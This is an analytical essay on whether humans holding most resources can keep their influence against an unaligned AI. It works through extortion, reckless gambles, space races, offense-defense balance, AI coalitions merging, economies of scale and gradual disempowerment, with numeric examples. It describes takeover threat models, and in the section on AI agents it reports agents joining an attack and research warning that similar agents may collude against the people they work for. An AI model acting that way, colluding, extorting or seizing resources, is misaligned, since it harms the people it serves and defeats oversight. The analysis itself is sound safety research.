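The most direct answer is to prevent any small group from being able to destroy the world. Humans would then keep 99 units and the AI 1 even if talks failed, so the AI would have nothing to bargain with. Compared with giving up half, this protection would be worth up to 49 units to humans. It would also protect against an AI that wants destruction for its own sake and against accidents caused by haste, which bargaining cannot prevent.

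How much protection they need depends partly on physics. A comment on Carlsmith's talk suggests that vacuum decay might allow agents with few resources to destroy everything unless there is policing everywhere. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which empty space changes into a more stable state, and the change spreads outward at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it. If someone could, an extortionist might need far less than 1% of the world's resources, and distance would not protect everyone else.

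The same comment raises the possibility of a race to launch space probes, which would make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere in time. Humans with 99% of the resources might win the race, but they would have to send police with the first settlers. Such thorough policing carries its own risks. Carlsmith worries that restraining competition may require oppressive or brittle forms of control, and an unaligned AI would have much to gain by taking over a force able to stop anyone anywhere from destroying the world.

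## Accounting for risks and acts that careful people refuse

An AI that never threatens anyone can still destroy the world by accident, which Christiano calls recklessness. Some ways of gaining influence, such as releasing self-copying machines to mine the ocean floor, are productive but could kill everyone. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use these methods freely, while people who do care must use slower methods or spend resources on safeguards.

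In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano treats recklessness as a minor problem because causing extinction on purpose looks far easier than causing it by accident. If that is right, a world that has survived its own technology must have defended itself against deliberate attackers, and most of those defences should also stop careless people. He admits that this depends on technology and could change.

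Whether attackers or careless agents pose the greater risk also depends on how many of each there are. Suppose ten agents try to destroy the world, each with a 5% chance of success, while a thousand careless agents each run a 0.1% risk of destroying it. Each attacker is fifty times as dangerous as each careless agent, but the careless agents together have a 63% chance of destroying the world, compared with 40% for the attackers.

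Wei Dai thought deliberate destruction should be listed separately. Some people would like to end all life to end suffering, and they could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, since they don't have to gather and keep resources and need to succeed only once.

### A gamble that puts everyone at risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a method multiplies its user's resources by 20 but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Humans start with 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI starts with 1. If only the AI uses the method and the world survives, the AI has 20 units and humans still have 99, which is 83% of the total. Including the 10% chance that nothing is left, humans' expected share is about 75%.

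| Who gambles | Chance that the world survives | Humans' expected share | AI's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Only the AI | 90% | 74.9% | 15.1% |
| Only humans | 90% | 90.0% | 0.05% |
| Both, independently | 81% | 80.2% | 0.8% |

If the AI is going to gamble anyway, humans do better to copy it than to hold back. Copying restores the 99 to 1 ratio, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, but humans still lose almost a fifth of what they would have had if nobody had gambled. Copying a strategy can therefore be a poor response even when it is easy. Preventing the AI's gamble is worth 19 percentage points more to humans than matching it.

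The table treats humans as a single gambler, but in Taylor's proof each of the 99 groups copies the AI separately. If each of the hundred gambles, including the AI's, carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 38,000. Even if only one group gambled along with the AI, humans' total expected share would fall from 75% to 69%. A group that cared only about itself might gamble anyway, because its own expected share would rise from less than 1% to almost 12%.

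Lukas Finnveden described the general problem in a comment on Christiano's post. Avoiding extinction is a public good. Smaller groups have less reason to contribute to it but benefit just as much from the care that larger groups take, so they may end up with more than their share. In the example, an AI that wanted only to maximize its expected share would gamble alone even if the chance of ending everything were 94%. Humans with a 99% share shouldn't accept even a 1% risk, because the gamble can hardly increase their share.

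### Moral limits

Humans may also refuse a method because it is wrong. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith distinguished two sources of competitive disadvantage. One is the difficulty of pointing an AI at the right goal, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The other is the goal itself. If people won't lie, cheat or steal, an AI perfectly aligned with them won't either, and better alignment methods won't remove that disadvantage.

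Measurements of the alignment tax can combine needless refusals with refusals the developer may want, such as refusing to write malicious software. A better training method could reduce the needless refusals, but not the loss of business from people who wanted the malicious software.

Carlsmith also worried that the most competitive strategies might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but he thought that was too little evidence to rule out a harsher system that could outcompete them. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might gain resources most efficiently by running vast numbers of programs that suffer as they work. It might even choose such a method so that humans couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. The method would have to be nearly as productive as the best harmless one, or the AI would mainly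 be handicapping itself.

In the 99-to-1 case, humans lose little by forgoing a one-time advantage of this kind. Suppose a cruel method doubles its user's resources. If only the AI uses it, humans still hold 98%. By copying the AI they would regain one percentage point, but they would cause 99 times as much suffering as the AI does. The choice is harder for humans who start with 60%, since refusing would leave them with 43%. Whether keeping those 17 points of influence would justify the suffering is a moral question that the strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help to answer. If the cruel method also made the AI grow faster every year, even humans who started with 99% would eventually fall behind if they refused to use it.

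Moral limits aren't always a competitive disadvantage. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that agents with bad values may have limits and weaknesses of their own. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. It would be very surprising if none of them had any advantage over good values. It is therefore more useful to ask which rivals are likely to appear. He also doubted that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. An honest group may do well where trade depends on trust, but badly where nobody can check whether others are lying.

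Another questioner asked why competition wouldn't reward goodness, as markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has the money. AIs without consciousness, he said, could run a thriving trade in staples and paperclips that nobody would enjoy.

### Time spent thinking

Careful people also need time to decide what is right. Carlsmith suggested that less reflective agents may have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can go ahead without delay. One commenter on his talk applied this to a race to launch space probes, where people who wanted to reflect first would start late.

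How much humans lose by starting late depends heavily on how fast the probes are. Suppose the unaligned AI launches probes at 90% of the speed of light, while humans think for a thousand years and then launch at the same speed. The AI's probes will reach every destination a thousand years before the humans' probes. If the first to arrive can keep what it finds, an AI that began with 1% of the resources could end up with nearly everything outside the solar system.

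Now suppose that humans use the thousand years, or their greater wealth, to build probes that travel at 91% of the speed of light. These overtake the AI's probes after about 82,000 light-years. By then, the AI has reached nearly all of the Milky Way, but humans arrive first at Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy (2.5 million light-years away), and at everything beyond it. This simple calculation leaves out the expansion of the universe and any stops for fuel. In it, a small, lasting difference in speed matters much more than the launch date, which supports Christiano's view that a few decades hardly matter on an astronomical scale, provided that humans' probes end up slightly faster.

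Humans might also never launch a space colonization effort. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers AIs that work for companies, police forces, militaries or governments. The people in charge may not support colonizing space, or it may fall outside the organization's mandate. An aligned AI capable of matching its rival's expansion could then lack permission to do so.

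### Waste that everyone regrets

Carlsmith distinguished competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that favours bad values. An arms race is an example of the first kind, because both sides build huge arsenals although both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. A race to colonize the universe could work the same way, with each side burning resources to travel faster although all would have preferred to go slowly. The economist Robin Hanson called this burning the cosmic commons.

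In this example, two equally matched sides compete for 100 galaxies. A side that races burns 40% of the resources in every galaxy it reaches. If only one side races, it reaches 90 of the galaxies first. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each side has left.

| Who races | Humans keep | Paperclip maximizer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 |
| Only the paperclip maximizer | 10 | 54 |
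| Both | 30 | 30 |

The paperclip maximizer gains a little by racing alone, but humans can copy it, and then each side has only 30. An agreement not to race would give each side 20 more. Such agreements can be hard to reach and enforce, but both sides have a reason to try because neither wants the waste. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can solve many of these problems, and many people hope that better technology will make it easier to commit credibly.

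The gamble with the multiplier of 20 could be a problem of either kind. If both sides gamble, the AI expects 0.8% instead of 1%. An AI that cares about its expected share, and knows that humans will copy it, should therefore agree that neither side will gamble. A truly reckless AI ignores the outcomes in which the world ends. In the other outcomes it holds 1% whether both sides gamble or neither does, so it gains nothing from an agreement, and humans would have to stop it in some other way.

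### Values that prize growth for its own sake

Carlsmith's main example of competition that favours bad values is a locust-like agent that values growth and resource consumption for their own sake. It arrives in a galaxy and burns everything there as fast as possible, perhaps to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't do this, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. Humans could copy the strategy and keep pace, but they would have nothing left either.

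Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the locust-like agent has no reason to regret the waste. Carlsmith concluded that humans can't reach an agreement with it to slow down. He compared the attempt to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner. The same problem could arise with weapons if such an agent enjoyed building them.

This conclusion may be too strong. If the agent cares about how much it consumes, and not about racing as such, the two sides could divide the universe. Suppose a race would give each side 50 galaxies, as in the table, with humans burning 40% of theirs and keeping 30 galaxies' worth. Humans could instead offer the agent 55 galaxies to burn without a race and keep the other 45 intact, which would leave both sides better off. The agreement would have to hold for millions of years, though, and an agent that always wants more would be tempted to break it.

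Agents like this can appear without anyone designing them. Carlsmith described a gradual pressure towards such values, because agents that come to want power and growth for their own sake may compete better than those that want them for other purposes. Hanson's argument about colonization depends on a similar selection. The colonists who reach new places first tend to descend from those who put the most into getting there, whatever the majority back home would have preferred.

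Carlsmith wasn't certain that a universe of such agents would be worthless. They might be conscious, since they would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness may come with any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself. Their world might also be varied and constantly changing, unlike endless copies of a paperclip. He came to regret the word "locust", which makes these beings sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. But he thought unlimited competition could plausibly lead to a very bad world, where few would have reason to be kind to the weak. He thought the best futures would require limits on competition, though these limits bring their own dangers.

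### Would defenders keep what they have?

The damage that locust-like agents could do depends on whether they can take resources from others. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that conflict in space mostly favours defenders. On that view, letting such agents spread unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. Space is so large that reaching anything in it takes a lot of time and energy, so whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the resources for defence, and an attacker would have to use far more to take the rest. The commenter still wanted serious precautions if defenders turned out not to have the advantage, or while nobody was sure.

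The 20% estimate assumes that humans reach most places first. An advantage for defenders also protects whatever the locust-like agents reach first. With an 80% chance of keeping everything they reach first and a 20% chance of losing it all, humans could expect 79% of the universe if they reached 99% of it first, but only 40% if they reached half and 8% if they reached a tenth. In the table, they reach a tenth when only the other side races.

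The estimate also leaves out destructive acts that win nobody any resources. The same commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that someone could trigger something like vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in its path. If, for illustration, someone would do so in half of the cases where it is possible, the 79% would fall to about 63%. The defence would also be weaker if an attacker could set off supernovas or black holes.

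The most detailed case for the defence is Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. It considers an attack from a neighbouring galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, using three kinds of weapon:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. Working together, the lasers of a whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to break up the Earth in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but has almost no chance of hitting something that moves at random.
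- **Projectiles** travelling at close to the speed of light can steer towards their targets. At 90% of light speed, however, they arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. If the defender sees the launch, it has plenty of time to push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them did.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down before they arrive, and their exhaust makes them visible for thousands of years. They then have to fight far from home against a defender with the industry of a whole galaxy.

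Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises nine objections, including an alleged error by a factor of ten billion in the optics of the lasers, but accepts that his main conclusion may survive. Diffraction, the natural spreading of a light beam, does make the attacker's task very hard. To keep a beam of visible light no wider than the Earth after 2.5 million light-years, an attacker would need a mirror, or a synchronized group of mirrors, roughly a million kilometres across.

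To protect itself against lasers, the defender also has to scatter its population and industry among billions of moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than fixed structures around stars. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate similarly worried that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge. An agent that took no precautions could grow faster until somebody attacked it.

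An attacker in a war between galaxies would probably lose more than it gained. That should deter a paperclip maximizer, which could make more paperclips by staying at home, and a locust-like agent that wants to consume as much as possible. It should not deter an agent that enjoys fighting or wants to destroy its rivals no matter what it loses. A scattered civilization that had prepared well might survive even against such enemies.

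The larger difficulty is that these arguments are about two mature civilizations in different galaxies. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that people usually understand the balance between attack and defence as a feature of two particular opponents and a particular territory, not as a general condition of the world like the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The humans and the unaligned AI in the 99-to-1 case start on the same planet. Even if one moved to Neptune, light would get there in about four hours, so the attacker's information would hardly be out of date.

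Defenders may have some advantages at close range too. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance near Earth decisively towards defence. Destroying a few satellites leaves most of the network working. But satellites have few places to hide, and their owners must launch every replacement from the ground. People are also much harder to replace than satellites, and nearly all of them live on one planet, whose position an attacker can predict for millions of years. Humans would have to survive this early, close-range contest before distance could do much to protect them.

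## Comparing a united AI coalition with divided humans

In the early contest on one planet, a united side may beat a richer one that can't agree on what to do. Christiano lists this as case 9 in *The strategy-stealing assumption* and credits Wei Dai with the idea. If AIs can write down their goals, they may merge them into one explicit compromise and hand their resources to a single AI that pursues it. People can't write down what they want in the long run, so they need institutions to govern shared resources.

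An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples could end their conflict by building a new AI that spends half its resources on each product, and giving it everything they own. They would have to draft the compromise carefully, because if they told the new AI to make as many objects of either kind as possible, and staples took less wire, it would make only staples. Two groups of people who share a computing centre can't settle their differences so permanently, because neither group knows what it will want from the centre in fifty years. Even if they agree on half each, they still have to decide together about repairs, expansion and defence.

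### Copies, allies and rivals

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because managers and employees have aims of their own. He thought AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, since they could create a third AI to act for both.

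Copies of one model can unite more easily than other AIs, provided that they want the same thing. Copies of a paperclip maximizer don't care which of them makes the paperclips, but copies that each want a high score for themselves, or each serve a different customer, can have conflicting goals. *AGIs as collectives* (2020) argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy a single advanced AI many times. The copies can share what they learn without merging, and the paper argues that sharing will make them work more efficiently.

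Different models that share a goal have nothing to bargain over, but each must find out whether the other is telling the truth about its goal. Rivals with different goals also have to agree on a split and prevent cheating. They might design a joint successor, build it where both can watch, and transfer their resources to it gradually. Nobody has shown that today's AIs can do this. A neural network's goal may be too entangled with the rest of the network to extract, and software that can copy itself elsewhere may be able to break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a person could.

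In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai argued that an alignment method meant to keep AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. A corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to somebody else, because its owner must be able to change both it and any successor it builds. If Alice's AI merged with Bob's and either owner could change the result, Alice could turn it against Bob. If both had to approve every change, they would have created a small institution, which could deadlock in the ways institutions usually do.

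Wei Dai also doubted Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. AIs that can merge would not need such laws.

### When size matters

Taylor's proof doesn't require the 99 human groups to coordinate, but in it each group has as many resources as the AI. That is one percent of the world's resources, roughly as much as a mid-sized national economy has, and many people will act in much smaller groups. This puts them at a disadvantage only if large groups get more out of each unit of resources than small ones do.

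Many industries reward size. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributed this to fixed costs, network effects, and the savings when monopolies in different industries merge and stop overcharging each other. But companies eventually stop growing, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. He argued that a company staffed by AIs all loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs of conflicting aims and could therefore grow much larger.

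Epoch AI gives a reason specific to AI. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one that gets more done with the same computing power. If prices stay the same, the developer's output more than doubles.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group's output is its resources raised to the power a. If a is 1, a group's size doesn't affect its output per unit of resources. If a is 2, doubling a group's resources quadruples its output. If the AI's 1% of resources counts as one unit, its output is 1 for any value of a. Humans hold the other 99 units. If they are split into 9,900 equal groups, each group has 0.01 units, and together they produce 9,900 × 0.01ᵃ. The table shows the human share of total output for groups of this size and larger.

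| a | 9,900 groups | 990 groups | 99 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If humans form ninety-nine groups, each as large as the AI, the disadvantage disappears, because each group produces exactly as much as the AI does. Humans don't have to unite any further, and groups a tenth of the AI's size recover most of the loss. In Epoch AI's mechanism, a = 1.2 means that doubling a developer's computing power makes each unit of it about 15% more productive, and a = 2 means that doubling it makes each unit twice as productive.

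A small advantage from size can still become decisive if it compounds. Suppose a is 1.2 and each group starts every round with its output from the round before. If humans are split into 9,900 groups, their share of the total falls to 97.5% after one round, 93% after two, 78% after three and 41% after four. Humans would do better to form larger groups early, even badly organized ones, than to spend four rounds designing the perfect institution.

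Small groups can also get economies of scale without uniting. Thousands of companies already rent the same few AI models, so they share the cost of training while competing with each other. They are at a disadvantage when they need something they can't rent, or can rent only from a supplier they don't trust.

Rohin Shah questioned whether conflicting aims are the main disadvantage of large organizations. In the large companies where he had worked, the problem was that the overall plan was too big and complex for him to understand easily, and loyal AIs might have the same problem. Wei Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could run its divisions as separate businesses and coordinate them only when that is worthwhile, an arrangement he took from Hanson. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the bigger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because Hanson had also said that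 even groups with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly.

One person with many copies of an aligned AI gets the same benefits from loyal workers as an unaligned AI does. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries may therefore nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AI that answers to a supreme leader or a small group. Shah thought existing laws and democratic control could prevent this in many places. Wei Dai replied that countries that resisted would have little say in the long run if they grew much more slowly as a result. If he is right, humans could keep their 99% only if a few people held nearly all of it.

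### Pooling human influence

Christiano suggests several ways for people to gain the benefits of size without first agreeing on their values, and these methods require very different amounts of trust.

Lotteries require the least. Suppose a hundred groups with 0.01 units each stake everything on a draw for the whole unit. Each group's expected resources stay the same, but if a is 2, its expected output rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. The groups have to trust the draw and make the losers hand over their resources, but they don't have to trust the winner, because the winner owes them nothing afterwards.

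If all 9,900 groups did this, the 99 winners would each match the AI. Common values would survive well, since about ten of the winners would hold a view shared by a tenth of the groups. But a view held by one group in a hundred would have about a 37% chance of disappearing. Most people would also refuse a 99% chance of losing all their influence, so large lotteries look like a last resort.

People could instead run joint projects and divide the gains equally. Suppose a is 2 and two groups have 0.9 and 0.1 units. Separately they would produce 0.81 and 0.01, and together they produce 1. Each gets half of the extra 0.18, which brings them to 0.9 and 0.1. They don't have to agree on how to use the proceeds, but they must trust the accounts, including the estimates of what each would have produced alone. A group can gain by exaggerating its own estimate. This method works well for money and computing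 power, which covers most of the plans Christiano considers easy to copy, but badly for things people can't divide, such as control of a government.

For those, members could let a manager act but keep the right to overrule particular uses of the pooled resources by a vote. They have to understand what the manager is doing, vote in time, and be sure that the manager will obey, but they needn't share the manager's values. If any one member of a hundred can block a plan, an unaligned AI has to manipulate only one person to stop the group from acting. If 51 members can redirect the resources, they can take what the other 49 put in. A majority vote that can stop a use but not choose a new one avoids both dangers, but leaves resources idle when people disagree.

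Delegation comes closest to the unity of merged AIs. Members of a group hand their resources to a person, an institution or an AI they all trust, and the delegate acts without asking them each time. The delegate has to be competent, honest, hard to manipulate and willing to return the resources. Members can reduce the risk by delegating for a limited time or purpose. An aligned AI might make a better delegate than any person, but only if people with different interests can all verify whom it serves.

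Wei Dai thought coordination could be anywhere from easy to very hard, and pointed to Hanson's view that governance is hard. Shah was more optimistic about the 99-to-1 case. He expected humans with aligned AI to keep at least 99% of the resources if they weren't fighting among themselves, and thought they could do even better by coordinating to shut down unaligned AIs, which would take agreements among governments and developers. The output example supports him if a is close to 1 or people can form groups of a reasonable size, but less so if a is near 2 and people stay divided.

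### How AI agents treat copies and strangers

In August 2026 METR, which evaluates advanced AI, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack in July. Hundreds of agents can therefore act together even when many others take no part.

Most controlled experiments use simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player facing a copy of itself still has a reason to cooperate if it expects the copy to make the same choice.

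In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar they were to their partner, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they included a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

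The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often as the score rose, and eventually never. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. So a model can refuse to cooperate even with a partner it believes is exactly like itself.

Kundu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation makes sense on this reasoning. Suppose both players are defecting, and one thinks the other would switch to cooperation with probability b if it did so itself. Its expected score from switching is 2b points instead of 1, so it should switch if b is above one half. Their theory gives the same threshold for a game in which several players pay into a common fund. In the experiments, however, the models had great difficulty cooperating with more than one partner. For games in general, the theory's guarantee also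 weakens as groups grow. With b at 0.95, two players can fall short of the best common choice by at most 5% of the range of possible payoffs, but ten players can do so by up to 37%.

Cooperation between different models depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. When five models played each other using scores based on their answers to moral or personality questions, they gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added. When the scores came from a very hard academic exam, on which their answers differed, they gained almost nothing. Some models also cooperated because of scores that were described as coming from random coin tosses. An agent that accepts such a score is easy to exploit, which is as much a problem for an AI coalition as for people relying on aligned AI.

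*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that telling a model it is playing a copy of itself can reduce cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could contribute any number of them to a pot, which the researchers increased by 60% and split equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The researchers told a model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, although its partner was really a different model.

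Telling GPT-4o that it was playing itself lowered its contribution by 2.3 points per round when both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, and raised it by 3.0 points when both had instructions to be selfish. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their partner was, these effects shrank to a 0.5-point drop and a 0.1-point rise. This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to predict what the same models would do outside the laboratory.

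In a further study, Long and Teplica had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and Qwen3 with selfish instructions contributed up to almost 2.5 points more per round when they knew that the others were copies. Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less and stopped cooperating sooner. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

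*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarizes earlier tests of models in repeated games, which also gave mixed results. Akata and colleagues found that models did well in games that reward pure self-interest and less well in games where mutual benefit requires trust. Willis and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more prone to create aggressive agents than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

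These games give each player separate winnings, so we can learn little from them about copies that share one goal. The results are more relevant to rival AIs, and to copies of one aligned model that work for different human groups. The agents of 9,900 human groups would often be such copies, and a tendency to cooperate with similar agents could replace some of the institutions that people find hard to build. But Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may also collude against the people they work for.

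## Checking whether people use their resources to keep influence

Even if the humans in the 99-to-1 case settled their differences and resisted every threat, they could still let their share shrink, because people want many things from their resources besides influence. They may spend on the present instead of the future (case 11 on Christiano's list), leave their property to heirs with different values (case 2), or entrust it to institutions with their own aims (case 3).

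Case 10 supposes that humans have part of their influence through simulated civilizations. Christiano gives it little weight because this is unlikely to be a large part of their influence and doesn't obviously break strategy-stealing.

### Spending and saving

People want good food, holidays and care for their parents, while an AI that wants paperclips in the distant future has no reason to spend anything on comfort today. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano supposes that the AI devotes all of its 1% of resources to influencing the future, and humans devote a tenth of their 99%. Humans then spend 9.9% of all resources on influence and the AI spends 1%, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%.

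He describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Whether it stays one-time depends on who saves. Suppose property earns 10% a year and the AI reinvests all its earnings. If every human reinvests a tenth of their earnings, humans' resources grow by 1% a year and the AI's by 10%. The AI catches up after about 54 years and then pulls ahead.

Now suppose that people who own a tenth of human property reinvest all their earnings, and everyone else spends theirs. Humans as a whole start out saving as much as before. But the savers' 9.9 units grow as fast as the AI's 1 unit, so the AI's share levels off at about 9%. Christiano's one-time loss fits this case. However, the savers eventually hold nearly all human influence, and everyone else's values count for very little.

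A lasting gap in saving, like a lasting alignment tax, would eventually leave even a large majority behind. The locust-like agents that Carlsmith describes would be especially hard to keep up with because they would never prefer to spend on something else.

Christiano suggests that a majority might regain lost influence by taxing savers. This works only if somebody saves the revenue. If a government takes half of everyone's savings and people spend the proceeds, humans have 4.95 units left and the AI has 0.5, so the AI's share is still 9%. If the government invests the revenue on humans' behalf, the AI's share falls to just under 5%. If the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and humans' by 1%, the government would have to take nine tenths of the AI's earnings every year to slow its growth to the human rate. It would also have to find out what the AI owned and resist its lobbying.

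Wei Dai found the "one-time advantage" reply "too glib". After long and careful reflection, people might conclude that they should have given the future far more weight. In that case, even a single loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. In Christiano's example, they lose 8 percentage points of all future influence. People who would still care little about the distant future after such reflection lose nothing important by their own standards.

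Wei Dai also noted that the loss of influence might recur if people's values are inconsistent over time. Someone might resolve every January to spend this year's earnings and save everything they earn from next year on. They would keep losing influence while always expecting to stop after one more year. An aligned AI could hold them to their plan, but only if they let it overrule what they want at the time.

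### Giving resources away

A persuasive adviser might talk an owner into giving a company to an unaligned AI, but people might also make such gifts without being manipulated. Christiano thought this second possibility probably belonged on his list. He wrote that even if researchers understand how to align AI, plenty of people may be busy with something else, and whatever values result from that will gain influence. For example, a donor might put an untested AI in charge of a foundation because it seems wiser than the trustees.

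*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this mistake to investing in a Ponzi scheme, which doesn't return the money when the investor asks for it. Someone who loses half their money this way still has the other half, so humans would lose nearly everything only if they kept making the mistake or if the AI grew faster than they did afterwards.

Repeated small mistakes add up slowly. If humans gave unaligned AI 1% of what they held every year, and both sides otherwise grew equally fast, humans would fall below half of their original share after 68 years. That leaves time to learn from early losses if people can see them. But if an AI managed a foundation well for thirty years before pursuing its own goal, nobody would have a reason to stop using it during those years.

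### Heirs and institutions

A paperclip maximizer can copy its goal exactly into every successor, while parents can't do this with their children. If each generation gives a value 90% of the weight its parents did, about 35% of the original weight remains after ten generations. Humans might still own 99% of everything, but they would use it for purposes that today's people don't share.

Values drift slowly compared with the pace of this contest, since ten generations take two or three centuries, and longer lives would slow the drift further. As with persuasion, the change is a loss only if people would regret it on reflection, and people who locked in their values now to prevent drift would also lock in their mistakes. But AI could speed up harmful drift by changing how ideas spread.

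Institutions can depart from their owners' wishes within a single lifetime. A pension fund is supposed to serve pensioners, but its managers also have careers to protect. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that institutions, like AI systems, are easier to build for goals that people can check. An AI that faithfully serves a company will therefore serve the company's measured targets, even if its shareholders want something else.

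Suppose institutions control a fifth of humans' 99 units for their own purposes. People then direct 79.2 units, institutions direct 19.8, and the unaligned AI has 1. The institutions are a much larger rival than the AI, and they may also save more than people do. A company that reinvests its profits to grow, owned by people who spend their dividends, will control a growing part of the human share.

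### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments have so far served people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

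In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, households stop earning wages and companies have less reason to produce what households want. More and more economic activity could go into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. People might still become richer in absolute terms, which would hide their loss of influence. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

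Government could change in a similar way. States funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason. Governments also have to take into account that police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force might never refuse.

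Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to survive and spread, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. This protection weakens if AI writes, recommends and increasingly reads what circulates. AI could also refine harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. Since culture shapes what people want, value drift that once took generations might take years.

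This could happen without any AI plotting or disobeying. Companies and governments could each adopt AI because it works better, and any that held back would lose to competitors that used it.

In the 99-to-1 case, AI that made human labour worthless would first shift influence among humans. Suppose 60 of their 99 units are the value of their labour and 39 are property. If nothing else changed, humans as a whole would still have 39 of the remaining 40 units, or 97.5%, but people who lived on wages would have lost nearly all their influence. Humans as a whole would lose theirs only if the owners also lost control of their property.

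### Would the owners notice?

The main reply to this argument is that owners of aligned AI would see what was happening and correct it. A shareholder's AI could read all of the company's accounts and warn that the company no longer served its owners, and a voter's AI could explain which law would weaken voters. On this view, if companies ended up producing things nobody wanted, their AI can't have been aligned with the shareholders.

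The reply works well for one owner with one company. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who see the problem still have to act together to correct it. A firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, even if both owners dislike where this leads. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

People's ability to correct the problem may also weaken at the same time as their influence over the economy. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence legislators and public opinion. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The tax on savers has the same weakness, because it protects humans' share of resources but puts more of that share under the control of whoever runs the government.

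Owning property may not be enough to keep influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A landowner could in principle have sold fields and bought factories, so the example is less discouraging for strategy-stealing than it seems. Such a move should be easier for people whose AI is as good at spotting investments as anyone's.

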